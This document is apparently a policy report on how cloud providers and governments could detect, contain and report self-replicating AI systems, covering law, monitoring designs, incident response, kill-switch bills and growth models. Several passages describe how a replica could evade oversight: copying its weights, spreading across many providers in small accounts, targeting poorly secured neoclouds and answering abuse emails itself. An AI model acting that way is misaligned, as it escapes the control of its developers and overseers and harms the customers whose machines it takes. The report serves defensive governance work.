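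*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) concerned the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit organisation that Congress established to collect reports of child abuse images. The trial court had concluded that neither NCMEC nor the email company AOL was a government actor, according to the Tenth Circuit's account in a later appeal. The appeals court disagreed about NCMEC, holding that it was a governmental entity or agent and had searched a man's email without a warrant, according to Justia's summary. If Congress set up a similar centre to collect alerts about AI replicas, the centre might need a warrant to open the files it received.

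A law that ordered every provider to search its customers' machines for replicas would probably make the providers agents of the government. Each search would then need a warrant or a recognised exception, such as consent. To get a warrant, investigators must show probable cause and describe the place they want to search. They could do this for one server that had received stolen weights from a hijacked machine, but not for 2 million accounts of which perhaps five belonged to a self-replicating system.

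A duty to check identities or keep billing records would be easier to defend, since US banks have had similar duties for decades.

### What does EU law allow?

The *Digital Services Act* (Council of the European Union, 2022), the main EU law on hosting companies, limits what governments may demand of them. Article 8 forbids any general obligation on providers to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. The act's recitals, or introductory notes, also rule out measures that would have the same effect in practice without imposing a formal duty.

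The ban probably covers rented servers. The act defines hosting as storing information at a customer's request, and the recitals list cloud computing as an example but leave the classification of each service to be decided case by case. A machine with a disk fits the definition well, better than a service that only performs calculations and stores nothing. Cloud services that act as infrastructure for someone else's website are exempt from the extra duties placed on social networks, because they don't themselves spread information to the public.

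Monitoring in a specific case is still allowed. In 2019 the EU's highest court held, in a dispute over a Facebook post, that a national court could order a host to remove identical copies of a post already found illegal. By that reasoning, a court could perhaps order a provider to look for one stolen weight file, but not for anything that behaves like a replica. A duty to measure power use might avoid the first half of Article 8, because power readings aren't information the customer stores, but the second half would still apply if the purpose was to find illegal activity.

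The act doesn't prevent voluntary searches. A host is normally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, and it keeps this protection if it investigates diligently and in good faith. According to the act's recitals, automated tools should be reliable enough to limit errors as far as possible. A test can classify nearly every account correctly even when most of its alarms are false, and the act doesn't specify which kind of error matters.

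Providers must describe such tools in their terms and conditions. All but the smallest must also report each year on the tools' accuracy and possible error rate. If a provider used a replica detector to enforce its terms in the EU, these reports could include the first public figures on how well such a detector works.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to data relating to an identifiable person, which can include an IP address. It doesn't protect a company's trade secrets. Its purpose limitation principle prevents a company from freely reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. Its data minimisation principle limits the company to the personal data that its purpose requires.

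Under the GDPR's recitals, network security is a legitimate interest as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Keeping flow records for a short time to catch break-ins should meet that standard, but reading every customer's prompts probably would not, particularly while nobody has confirmed a self-replicating AI system outside a test.

Patient data has stronger protection. When a hospital rents a server, the provider may process the patients' data only on the hospital's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. If the provider searched the data for its own purposes, it would become legally responsible for that use and would need its own justification. A legitimate interest in security isn't enough by itself to justify using health data.

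### Is the search for child abuse images a precedent?

Large technology companies already search customers' files for known images of child sexual abuse. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit, another US appeals court, described how Google does it. A trained reviewer identifies an image, and Google stores its hash and apparently deletes the image. Google then compares the hashes of later uploads with the stored ones. When it finds a match, it reports it to NCMEC, often without anyone opening the new file.

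US law requires cloud providers to report child sexual abuse material once they have actual knowledge of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. Heim and colleagues write that laws oblige providers to detect and report this material, which in the US is true only of reporting.

Ryan Maher uploaded a file to his Google account in January 2020, and Google reported a hash match the next day. Neither Google nor NCMEC looked at the picture, but the New York State Police opened it without a warrant. The court held that the police had gone further than Google, which had learned only that two hashes matched. Google's terms of service warned that it might review content, but they did not replace a warrant, which the match might well have justified. Maher's conviction stood because the police had reasonably believed that they didn't need a warrant.

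Matching weight files would work in much the same way, but a match would often prove less.

| | Child abuse images | Weight files |
|---|---|---|
| Is it illegal to have the file? | Yes | Not if it is an open model, but possibly if it is a stolen private one |
| Who can identify the original? | A trained reviewer | The model's developer |
| Does a changed copy still match? | Google's method also finds very similar images | An ordinary hash fails after any change |
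| What does a match show? | Someone has an illegal image | Someone has the model, but not that it copied itself |
| Where would the provider look? | In files uploaded to its own service | On a customer's rented disk, which may be encrypted |

The comparison works best for a developer's private weights. It fails for Qwen and other open models because customers can lawfully have the file, so a match would give the police little reason to search them.

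A method that also recognised altered weights would find more copies, but its makers would have to show that it was reliable. In the Maher case, the court noted that the government had offered no evidence of how reliable Google's matching technology was.

Civil-liberties groups worry that a system built to scan for one kind of material will later be used to scan for others. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, and that staff would review an account only after about 30 matches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and many other groups objected that governments would demand that Apple scan for other material too, such as political images. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

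The objection applies to weight files too. A government that disliked an open model could ask for its hash to be added to the list, and an outsider can't tell from a hash what the file contains. Providers could reduce the risk by listing only hashes of private weights, submitted by the developer that owns them. They could also have an independent auditor check each entry, but this would offer limited protection against a government that could change the law.

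### Should a provider be able to open a confidential machine?

Customers buy confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory, because they don't want to rely on a provider's promise not to look. A hospital might use it for patient records, and an AI developer for its weights. If a law required providers to be able to look inside these machines, customers would lose the protection they paid for.

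Such a law could also make self-replication easier when it depends on stolen weights. Confidential computing helps protect commercial models' private weights from intruders and dishonest staff, and a built-in access point for monitoring would give thieves another target.

The case for access to confidential machines is that memory scans and file matching couldn't otherwise detect a replica running on one. That loss is real but perhaps small, because those methods are weak against open models anyway and the provider would still have its own records. A better compromise would be to verify the identity of customers who rent confidential AI chips and limit how many a new customer can rent. Offering confidential machines wouldn't in itself be suspect under EU law, since the Digital Services Act's recitals state that offering encryption doesn't in itself count as facilitating illegal activity.

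Providers also have a commercial reason to resist monitoring. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could affect US providers' ability to sell abroad, including to foreign public bodies. A foreign ministry would have good reason to refuse a machine that the US government could order an American company to inspect.

### Can a competitor be trusted with the data?

Some large cloud providers develop AI models, or have close ties to a developer, and also rent servers to rivals. Telemetry they collected to find replicas could also reveal that a rival had begun a large training run. US and UK regulators were already examining relationships between cloud and AI companies when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024.

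Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have little effect on competition because it covers only large providers and their largest customers. This is less reassuring when monitoring for replicas, which would have to include small customers. The largest customers' plans are also the ones competitors would most like to know.

A provider could have software check the readings and show staff only the alarms. It could also keep the monitoring team apart from its AI developers, log every time someone opens a customer's data, and let an outside auditor inspect the log. These measures would reduce the temptation to misuse customer data, but customers would still depend on the provider to follow them. An independent provider with no AI models of its own has less reason to misuse it.

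### Could a provider look at less?

Aggregate thresholds are the least intrusive design. The provider adds up each customer's computing and looks more closely only when the total passes a threshold. This protects small customers' privacy well, but it would also miss a replica running on two chips, which would stay far below the threshold that Egan and Heim supported. A much lower threshold might catch an account filling up with copies, but the provider would have to check many more honest businesses.

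Hardware attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of the software it has loaded, would let a customer prove some facts about its work without showing anyone its files. But it is hard to decide which fact would rule out a replica, because a replica and an ordinary chatbot could load the same inference program and the same open model, and both would produce a valid statement. The instruction to copy itself might arrive later as text, which the statement wouldn't include because it covers only what was loaded at start-up.

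Limiting what a machine can do would be more useful. A customer running a chatbot could agree to send out no more than 1 GB a day, and the provider could enforce this on its network without reading any of the data. This limit is about 50 times the 20 MB of text that Bollinger and colleagues estimate a highly active agent might write. A 140 GB weight file would take 140 days to leave the machine. The limit wouldn't suit a customer who sends out video or makes large backups, and it wouldn't stop a new machine from downloading an open model from a public site.

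Another design starts with records the provider already has and looks further only when it finds a reason to.

1. For every customer, the provider checks account details, bills, machine orders and records of very large transfers.
2. If these raise an alarm, it examines chip readings for that customer and keeps its flow records for longer.
3. If the activity is still unexplained, it asks the customer what the machine is doing, or for permission to compare its files with a list.
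4. It reads content only with consent or on another clear legal ground, such as a warrant or the need to stop an attack on its own systems.

This design fits US and EU law best. The US exceptions are easiest to defend when a provider is investigating a particular intruder, and EU law permits proportionate monitoring in specific cases.

How much monitoring intrudes on privacy depends on how often the early checks raise false alarms, because each one exposes an honest customer to a closer look. A provider that opened every flagged account would mostly be reading honest customers' files.

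Smaller providers may object that they can't afford the staff for all these steps, and civil-liberties groups may object that a step meant for suspects could become routine. Published counts of how many customers reach each step would help outsiders judge whether that is happening. The steps can also be too slow, since a replica could copy itself within an hour, and a customer who receives a question on Friday evening may not answer until Monday.

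## What should a provider do after an alarm?

A provider should start with the steps it can undo. Within minutes, it can copy a machine's disk or block its network access, and it can lift the block if the alarm was false. But it can't restore a deleted machine if it didn't copy the disk first. No cloud provider appears to have published a procedure for handling a self-replicating AI system, so most of the steps below come from ordinary practice for handling hacked servers.

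### The first hour

Staff first have to confirm the alarm. They can check whether the customer often deploys software this way and whether another suspicious machine sent the large file. If the file matches a developer's private weights, the developer can tell them whether the machine is one of its own.

Air and colleagues' agents needed only 30 to 60 minutes per replication, so a provider that spends an hour checking an alarm may allow another copy. But acting without checking would also cut off honest customers. In the invented example with two independent tests, 20 of the 24 remaining alarms were false, so automatically cutting off every flagged customer would disconnect five honest ones for every replica. That makes sense only if a replica does more than five times as much harm in an extra hour as an hour's outage does to an honest customer. This might be true if the outage interrupts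 a student's experiment, but it probably isn't if it affects a hospital.

Staff can preserve evidence while they are still checking, because copying a disk usually doesn't interrupt the machine. The copy contains everything the customer stored, so the provider can reduce the risk to privacy by locking it away unread until it has consent or another legal ground to open it. Similarly, under US law the government can tell a provider to keep records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while it seeks a court order. Siddik also recommends deciding in advance who may pause a system and who must notify others.

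The provider should next limit the machine's network access. A full block stops both copying and attacks, but also takes an honest customer's service offline. A narrower block could stop large outgoing transfers, connections to new addresses and orders for more machines, while letting a chatbot on the same server keep answering its users. The provider could apply the narrower block much sooner because a mistake would do the customer less harm. It wouldn't stop a system from sending its short instructions to an address it already used, so staff should move to a full block if the evidence gets stronger.

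Staff also need to check that a full block worked, because changing firewall rules can leave existing connections open. Even behind the block, a replica that has its own copy of the model weights can keep running and might delete files, which is another reason to copy the disk early.

### Isolate the machine or delete it?

Isolation cuts a machine off from the network but keeps its contents. Deletion removes the machine and usually its disks, so the provider can rent the hardware to someone else.

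The main argument for isolating a machine rather than deleting it is that one replica may contain the information needed to find the others. In Air and colleagues' international chain, each machine had the next one's address in a local file. Deleting the second machine would have stopped one copy but removed the easiest way to find the third. A disk may also contain stolen logins, whose owners need a warning, and the agent's harness, which the provider could fingerprint and search for elsewhere.

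Deletion is more certain than isolation to keep the system offline, since someone could reconnect an isolated machine by mistake. It also frees the chips. Two idle H100s would cost a provider $120 to $192 a day in lost rent at Air and colleagues' prices. But staff can usually save the evidence without holding the chips, by copying the disk and memory before they shut the machine down and rent out the chips again. AWS has charged about 5 cents per gigabyte a month for disk copies, so a 500 GB copy would cost about $25 a month.

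The provider has to copy the data it needs before stopping the machine, because some AI servers have fast local disks that lose their contents when the machine stops, and customers often put large weight files there. An ordinary copy of a virtual machine also leaves out the memory on the AI chips. On a bare-metal server, the provider may be unable to copy the local disks from outside, so it may have to set the whole server aside.

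If the machine belongs to a hijacked customer, deleting it would also destroy the customer's data. The FBI dealt with a similar problem in 2021, when a court allowed it to enter hundreds of hacked Microsoft Exchange email servers. The FBI copied the intruders' access tool as evidence and then deleted only the tool. It could do this because it knew exactly which file to remove, whereas Air and colleagues' replicas differed from one run to the next.

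Immediate deletion is therefore best kept for a machine that is doing serious harm and that staff can't isolate.

### The customer, the account and the linked machines

Contacting the customer can resolve many false alarms. But if an agent controls the account, it may read and answer the provider's email, and if a person released the system on purpose, contact would warn them. Staff should first limit the machine's network access, then call the customer on a phone number registered before the alarm.

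Normal notice periods are too long for a self-replicating AI system. Google Cloud's standard terms give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy, and AWS asks for a reply to an abuse notice within 24 hours. Each copy in the international chain took about 54 minutes, so 24 hours is enough for 26 generations. However, both companies reserve the right to suspend a customer immediately, for example to protect other customers or their own systems.

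It is less clear that providers could use this right against a system that rents its machines and attacks nobody. Google's policy forbids customers from intentionally distributing worms, which fits a system that breaks into servers much better than one that rents them. Heim and colleagues give airlines as an example of private companies that enforce public rules, since airlines must refuse boarding for specified violations. Cloud providers have no comparable list of violations for self-replication, so they should say in their terms which kinds of copying they forbid.

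Suspending an account stops it from ordering more machines, but it may also shut down dozens of unrelated machines. If someone has stolen the login, the provider can cancel the login and its access keys and leave the owner's other machines running. If the AI system opened the account itself, the provider has little reason to keep any part of the account active.

Staff shouldn't wait for the suspension to search for linked machines, because flow records expire and short-lived machines disappear. A single link should only prompt a check of the linked machine. Staff can isolate each copy as they confirm it.

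The provider then has to warn anyone it has found to be at risk, such as the owners of stolen logins and the companies whose servers the system contacted. If the weights are private, the provider should also tell the model's developer. Other providers may be hosting the remaining copies.

### How complaints from victims arrive

The first report will often come from someone the system has attacked. The victim usually knows only an internet address and a time. Public registries show which company holds the address and generally list a contact for abuse complaints, and the large providers also have web forms. AWS accepts reports of abuse such as port scanning, intrusion attempts and malware. A victim would probably choose one of these categories, because a break-in by a replica looks like any other break-in.

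The provider uses the address and time in the complaint to identify the customer, then typically forwards the complaint to them. It needs the time because it may give the same address to another customer minutes later. Forwarding works well if the customer has been hacked and wants to know, but if the AI system controls the account, the complaint goes to the system. On a GPU marketplace, the address may belong to the machine owner's network company, which may never have heard of the marketplace's customer.

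In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to let anyone report illegal content electronically. An abuse team that handles each complaint separately could close ten of them without noticing that all ten machines were running the same agent. The team could check each complaint against the family tree of machines before closing it.

### What if the provider is wrong?

If a provider mistakenly blocks a server that a hospital rents to read scans, the hospital could lose a diagnostic service within seconds. Disruption from a provider's mistake can also last for days. In May 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, because a setting had been left blank. No security alarm was involved, but members lost online access to their accounts for about a week. The fund had kept backups with another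 company, which helped it recover.

Appeals don't always correct a mistake. In 2021 Google closed the account of a father in San Francisco after its software flagged photos he had taken of his son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google rejected his appeal.

Contracts offer suspended customers little compensation. AWS's customer agreement excludes service credits for time spent under suspension and generally limits the company's liability to the fees paid for the service over the previous 12 months. For a customer running two H100s continuously, that limit would be about $44,000 to $70,000 at Air and colleagues' prices, and a hospital could lose far more from a suspension.

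EU law gives customers somewhat more protection. The Digital Services Act requires a host to explain a suspension for illegal content or a breach of its terms, and customers can seek compensation if the host breaks the act's rules. But the act's formal complaints system covers online platforms such as social networks, not ordinary hosting. A provider that suspended a customer by honest mistake and properly explained the suspension might owe nothing under the act.

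Providers could let hospitals and similar customers register critical machines in advance. Staff would at first apply only the narrow block to these machines, and would phone a named person before going further. An AI system that had taken over such a machine would gain some time, but it couldn't easily send out its weights. Customers also need a way to appeal to someone who can restore service within the hour.

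### Who has to be told?

Current reporting rules cover damage, break-ins and some failures by AI developers. None clearly requires a cloud provider to report a suspected replica that pays for its servers and has harmed nobody.

| Rule | Who reports | What and when | Would it cover a suspected replica? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | Cloud and data-centre companies, among others | A significant incident, with a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 | If it seriously disrupts services or could do others considerable damage |
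| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Possibly, if the developer's own model causes serious harm |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Actively exploited flaws and severe incidents, with a warning within 24 hours | Only if it exploits or compromises such a product |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | If loss of control causes death or injury, or in a few other cases |

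The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act comes closest to mentioning self-replication. Developers who sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and its examples of such breaches include a model copying out its own weights. This duty falls on the developer, who may not know what is running on a rented server.

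Two other rules could apply to the provider. Under the Digital Services Act, a host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. In the US, listed companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A single replica running on two chips would very likely not be material.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that "loss of control" now appears in several laws and company policies without a shared, practical definition. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has the same problem. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, writes in the opinion piece *Cyber security* that the bill's new AI clause covers incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked for an example in November, the minister said he might have to write to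 her. Miller also objects that reporting near misses would be voluntary. This matters for replication because a provider that stops the first copy in time has only a near miss to report.

The government said on 12 October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A duty to report every alarm would overwhelm regulators with false ones. A better rule would require providers to report a replica once staff have confirmed it, even if it has done no damage.

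### Plans for a loss of control

Researchers have begun to plan for outbreaks that a single provider couldn't handle. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the non-profit research organisation RAND, is the broadest review. It finds no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommends holding regular drills, agreeing on rules for escalation and tracking computing resources. It also warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant resources before anyone detects it.

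The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of five warning levels, numbered 0 to 4. Signs seen only in research are level 1, and isolated incidents in real use are level 2. The replication experiments would belong at level 1, and one confirmed replica on a customer's account would probably raise the level to 2. The scale could help a provider decide whom to alert, but the provider would still need its own rule for when to disconnect a machine.

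Gruetzemacher (2026) divides the work into containing the system, neutralising the threat and making society more resilient, and argues that most earlier research concentrated on prevention. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior US officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in the exercise was working out who was responsible. A cloud provider's account records and copied disks could supply some of that evidence, which is another reason to avoid quick deletion.

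The last resorts are far more destructive. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a worldwide internet shutdown, high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. The first two would cut off far more hospitals and businesses than any mistaken suspension could.

### Can a government order a shutdown?

Courts can already authorise the seizure of particular servers. Proposals for broader emergency powers followed the Hugging Face intrusion, and the leading US proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, targets AI developers. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to limit, suspend or shut down a model, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Grounds for an order include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or gaining unauthorised access to its own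 weights. The developer would have to carry out the order itself and preserve the weights and operational records. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn their company at least $500 million a year. An order could stop a commercial model before it copied itself, or cut off an agent that depends on an API. It would do little about a copy of an open-weight model running on rented chips, because the developer can't reach the machine. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions. Two members of the House introduced the bill in July 2026, and it will lapse in early January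 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

An MP's proposal, reproduced in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would let British ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems inside them, in an emergency. Lord Clement-Jones later proposed a "kill switch" in the House of Lords. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the government resisted it, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports another objection, that British firms depend on foreign technology. A British order also couldn't directly switch off a replica in Finland or India.

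Gowling WLG's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes a more limited power in the bill. Ministers could direct organisations to take specific, proportionate steps during a major cyber incident, possibly including temporary network isolation. Isolating a replica's machine would often be more useful than closing a whole data centre, since it could preserve the evidence and keep other customers online. Ministers would still need a provider to tell them which machine to isolate.

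The bill would also regulate most data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. One megawatt is enough for roughly 100 eight-chip servers at about 10 kilowatts each, so a small site below the threshold could still have enough chips for many replicas. Cloud services are already regulated separately. In early December 2026, IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as upcoming.

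## Would monitoring work if only some providers took part?

If only some cloud providers monitored their machines, a self-replicating AI system would still spread much more slowly, but it would stop spreading only if somebody also removed replicas from the machines those providers don't control. The effect depends heavily on where else the system can go, and the providers with the worst security are the easiest to break into.

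### A simple growth model

The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose each replica makes 0.5 new ones a day on average. If nobody removes any, the population doubles every 1.4 days (0.69 ÷ 0.5, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Now suppose 80% of new replicas land with providers that remove them at once, and the other 20% land with providers that never remove them. Each surviving replica then adds only 0.1 lasting copies a day, and doubling takes 6.9 days. In general,

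growth per day = new replicas per day × share landing elsewhere − daily removal rate elsewhere.

At 80% coverage, growth stops only if the removal rate elsewhere is above 0.1 a day, meaning a replica there survives less than ten days on average.

| New replicas removed at once | Growth per day | Doubling time | Replicas after 30 days, starting from one | Average survival elsewhere that would stop growth |
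|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.4 days | 3.3 million | Under 2 days |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.8 days | 1,800 | Under 4 days |
| 80% | 0.1 | 6.9 days | 20 | Under 10 days |
| 95% | 0.025 | 28 days | 2 | Under 40 days |

The first four columns assume that nobody removes replicas elsewhere. Even so, 80% coverage would leave investigators with 20 replicas to find after a month instead of millions. If they didn't use the extra time to remove them, the 20 would grow to about 160,000 after four months.

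Ordinary security teams might not be quick enough to stop the growth. Mandiant's median time for detecting an intrusion is 10 days. If the other providers found and removed half of their replicas every 10 days, the removal rate would be about 0.07 a day, and the population would still double about every 23 days. The assumed copying rate is also slow compared with the international chain in Air and colleagues' experiment, where each copy took about 54 minutes. At that pace, replicas elsewhere would have to disappear within about four and a half hours on average to stop the growth.

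The model also assumes that the providers taking part remove replicas instantly. An average delay of an hour would make almost no difference at the assumed copying rate. With an average delay of a day, the doubling time would fall from 6.9 days to 4.5, because some replicas would copy themselves before anyone removed them.

The most doubtful assumption is that copies are spread across machines at random. A system that kept losing copies at one provider would have a reason to try another. If half of its copies ended up with providers that don't monitor, the population would double every 2.8 days, even if the monitoring providers owned 80% of the machines.

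Another assumption, that failed attempts cost nothing, makes the model too pessimistic. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a preprint from researchers in Singapore and at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical agent that earns money online, pays for its own computing and uses the surplus to start new copies. In its example, the agent earns $5 from a job such as designing a poster and pays $0.75 in running costs. At 80% coverage, such an agent would lose four copies for every one that survived. If each loss cost a day's rent on two H100s, the four would cost $480 to $768, and the agent would need the profit from more than 100 such jobs to cover them.

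When a provider removes a copy, its flow records may also show which machine sent the weights, and so where the parent replica is running. At 80% coverage, each surviving replica makes 0.4 copies a day that monitoring providers remove. If more than a quarter of those removals also led to the parent being removed, the population would stop growing, however fast the system copied itself. At 50% coverage, even removing the parent every time would only keep the population steady. The chance to remove parents is the best argument for sharing information, since the parent would be at a provider that doesn't monitor but might still act on a specific complaint.

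### How secure are the weakest providers?

In a 2026 X post reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, predicted that the next AI agents to go rogue would try to take over a neocloud "to run more copies". He wrote that neoclouds "have limited cybersecurity" and urged them to improve it, and he urged companies with strong cybersecurity models to help protect them. The quoted post gives no evidence about any particular company. CoreWeave and Nebius, two large neoclouds, list measures such as access controls, encryption and a partnership with the security company CrowdStrike, but these lists don't show how well the measures work.

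SemiAnalysis, a research company that rates cloud providers, has more direct evidence. Between April and July 2026, its staff tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that at some providers the testers could see information about other customers or break out of the container or virtual machine they had rented. In the worst case, they could run commands on another customer's machines, which they demonstrated using two accounts of their own. They relied on flaws that were already public, some for more than three years.

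A system with that kind of access could take over neighbouring machines without ordering anything, so the takeover would not appear in the control-plane log. Some providers also passed machines from one customer to the next without reinstalling everything, so closing an account there might not remove everything its user left behind.

Having neoclouds collect more telemetry to find replicas could give intruders more customer data to steal. One provider's monitoring dashboard used a key that could read every customer's measurements, including those of banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The data covered chip use, project names and how many requests customers' models were handling.

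SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells research, and the article promotes its security-checking tool and the next edition of its ratings. Nanos and colleagues describe individual cases without saying how many of the 25 providers had each problem, so the article doesn't establish a failure rate or prove the claim in its title. They expected AI to have caused a surge in newly disclosed software flaws, but they report no clear change in most of the statistics they checked. Every provider confirmed a fix or SemiAnalysis verified one, so these particular security holes should be closed.

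Large companies have the problem too. One of the Microsoft Azure environments that Nanos and colleagues tested had an outdated chip driver. But large providers generally do more to find flaws. Azure and Google offer six-figure rewards to outsiders who report them, while Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays for such reports. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) later listed recent breaches at several companies that host software or AI models, including Lightning AI and Fireworks, but they didn't link any of the breaches to self-replicating software.

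The growth model changes if some providers are less secure than others. Suppose the monitoring providers own 80% of all machines but only 40% of those an intruder could realistically take over. A system that spread by breaking in would then double every 2.3 days instead of every 6.9. Fixing the security of one weak neocloud could slow the spread more than recruiting another well-defended provider to monitor its machines.

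### Why each provider might see nothing unusual

A developer can switch off agents that run on its own machines, as OpenAI could in July 2026. In ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, describes an AI system arranging to run on an outside provider's chips, beyond its developer's control. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objects in the same article that OpenAI's agents only did what their training had rewarded, in test environments with very lax security. His objection is a good reason to doubt that today's agents want to escape, but a host would see the same traffic whatever the motive.

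Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on AI policy, predicts that groups of AI agents will run across dozens of cloud providers, which would make them "extremely difficult to dismantle". The agents might also use models from different developers, so no single developer could cut them all off.

Suppose a system has 100 replicas, each on two H100s, at a total cost of $12,000 to $19,200 a day. If they all ran in one account, somebody at the provider would probably notice a new customer growing that fast. If the system had four accounts at each of 25 providers, with one replica per account, every provider would see four apparently unrelated customers spending $120 to $192 a day each.

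The family tree of machines would also be split across providers. If the replicas were spread at random over 25 equally large providers, only 4% of new copies would be at the same provider as the replica that made them.

Combining providers' records could make weak evidence much stronger. In the invented example with 2 million accounts, a test wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest customers, or about 2,000. Suppose each of them had sent one very large file to an account at another provider that ran the same test. If the errors were independent, only about two of the files would have gone to an account that was also flagged. The real number would be higher, because a company moving its models from one cloud to another could look suspicious at both ends, but even a few dozen cases would be far easier to check than 2,000.

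### Finding training runs split across providers

The best-developed method for combining providers' records was designed to detect split training runs, not self-replicating AI systems. Egan and Heim worried that AI developers would avoid a reporting threshold by dividing a training run among several providers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how to detect this.

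1. The provider estimates three things about each job: the total number of calculations, the calculations per second, and the speed of the connections between servers.
2. If all three are above their thresholds, or the customer says the job is training, the provider labels it "training". If only one or two are, the label is "potentially training".
3. Someone then adds up each customer's flagged jobs over every possible period. Jobs that run one after another count together, since each could continue from the last one's half-trained weights. Jobs that run at the same time count together only if they exchange more than a set amount of data.
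4. An inspector takes a closer look at the customer if the combined total is above the legal threshold, or if the combined rate is high enough to train a leading model within about three to four years.

For monitoring to work across companies, providers would have to verify customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, identifying customers by code instead of name. Seferis and Fist point out that providers already collect most of the necessary measurements. They also argue that a customer can disguise training by adding fake activity but can't reduce the calculations that training needs.

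They argue for the method by considering possible ways to evade it, but don't test it on real providers' records. They name one case in which it would fail, when the parts of a training run hardly need to exchange data. Researchers have already cut the amount of data exchanged about 500-fold, but only for small models on four servers.

Seferis and Fist don't discuss replicas, and most of what makes their method work for training is missing.

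| What the method relies on | A large training run | A self-replicating system |
|---|---|---|
| A very large amount of computing | They suggest flagging jobs from 10^24 calculations | Two H100s would take about 16 years to get there |
| One customer code for all the jobs | Few companies can afford such a run | Each replica could use a different stolen or invented identity |
| Constant exchange of data | The parts regularly send each other updates | The weights move once, and the copy can then work alone |
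| Few providers | Fewer than ten can host such a run | SemiAnalysis alone tested clusters from 25, and a replica needs only one or two chips |
| Few suspects | Inspectors can tolerate false alarms | Millions of honest customers could cause false alarms |
| Time to respond | A run takes months | A copy can take less than an hour |

The idea of linking jobs through the data they exchange is useful for detecting replicas. For example, a provider could report every transfer above 50 GB from a machine that had recently received a file of about the same size. A central computer could then join these reports into chains, even if the accounts had different owners. This would miss small models and copies that download their weights from a public site, and it would also flag many backups.

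### Who would put the records together?

The quickest option is for the providers to run their own exchange. When one confirmed a replica, it would send the others fingerprints of the agent's harness and the addresses the machine had contacted. Banks have exchanged warnings about attacks in a similar way since 1999. US law is also less strict about giving customer records to another company than to the government.

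Competition law is a concern because these companies are rivals. If they exchanged customer lists, prices or spare capacity, they could use the information to divide up the market. A shared blacklist could also lead the whole industry to ban a customer because of one provider's mistake. Companies usually address these risks by sharing only technical details and letting each company decide how to respond. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break competition law. Congress added an explicit exemption in 2015, in a law set to expire in September 2025 unless renewed. A replica that attacks other machines would fit these rules fairly well, but one that pays for its servers and attacks nobody might not count as a cyber threat.

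Members would also have to trust each other. After SemiAnalysis's findings, a careful provider might hesitate to send sensitive warnings to a company that can't isolate its customers' systems from one another, since an intruder there could read the warnings. The exchange could share the most sensitive details only with members that had passed a security audit, and send other members only fingerprints to search for.

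Bad warnings would waste time at every provider that received them. If a shared fingerprint wrongly matched one honest account in 100,000, a provider with 2 million accounts would have 20 false alarms, which would take about five hours to check at 15 minutes each. Across 25 providers of that size, the total would be 125 hours. The exchange should therefore test each fingerprint on one provider's records before sending it to everyone.

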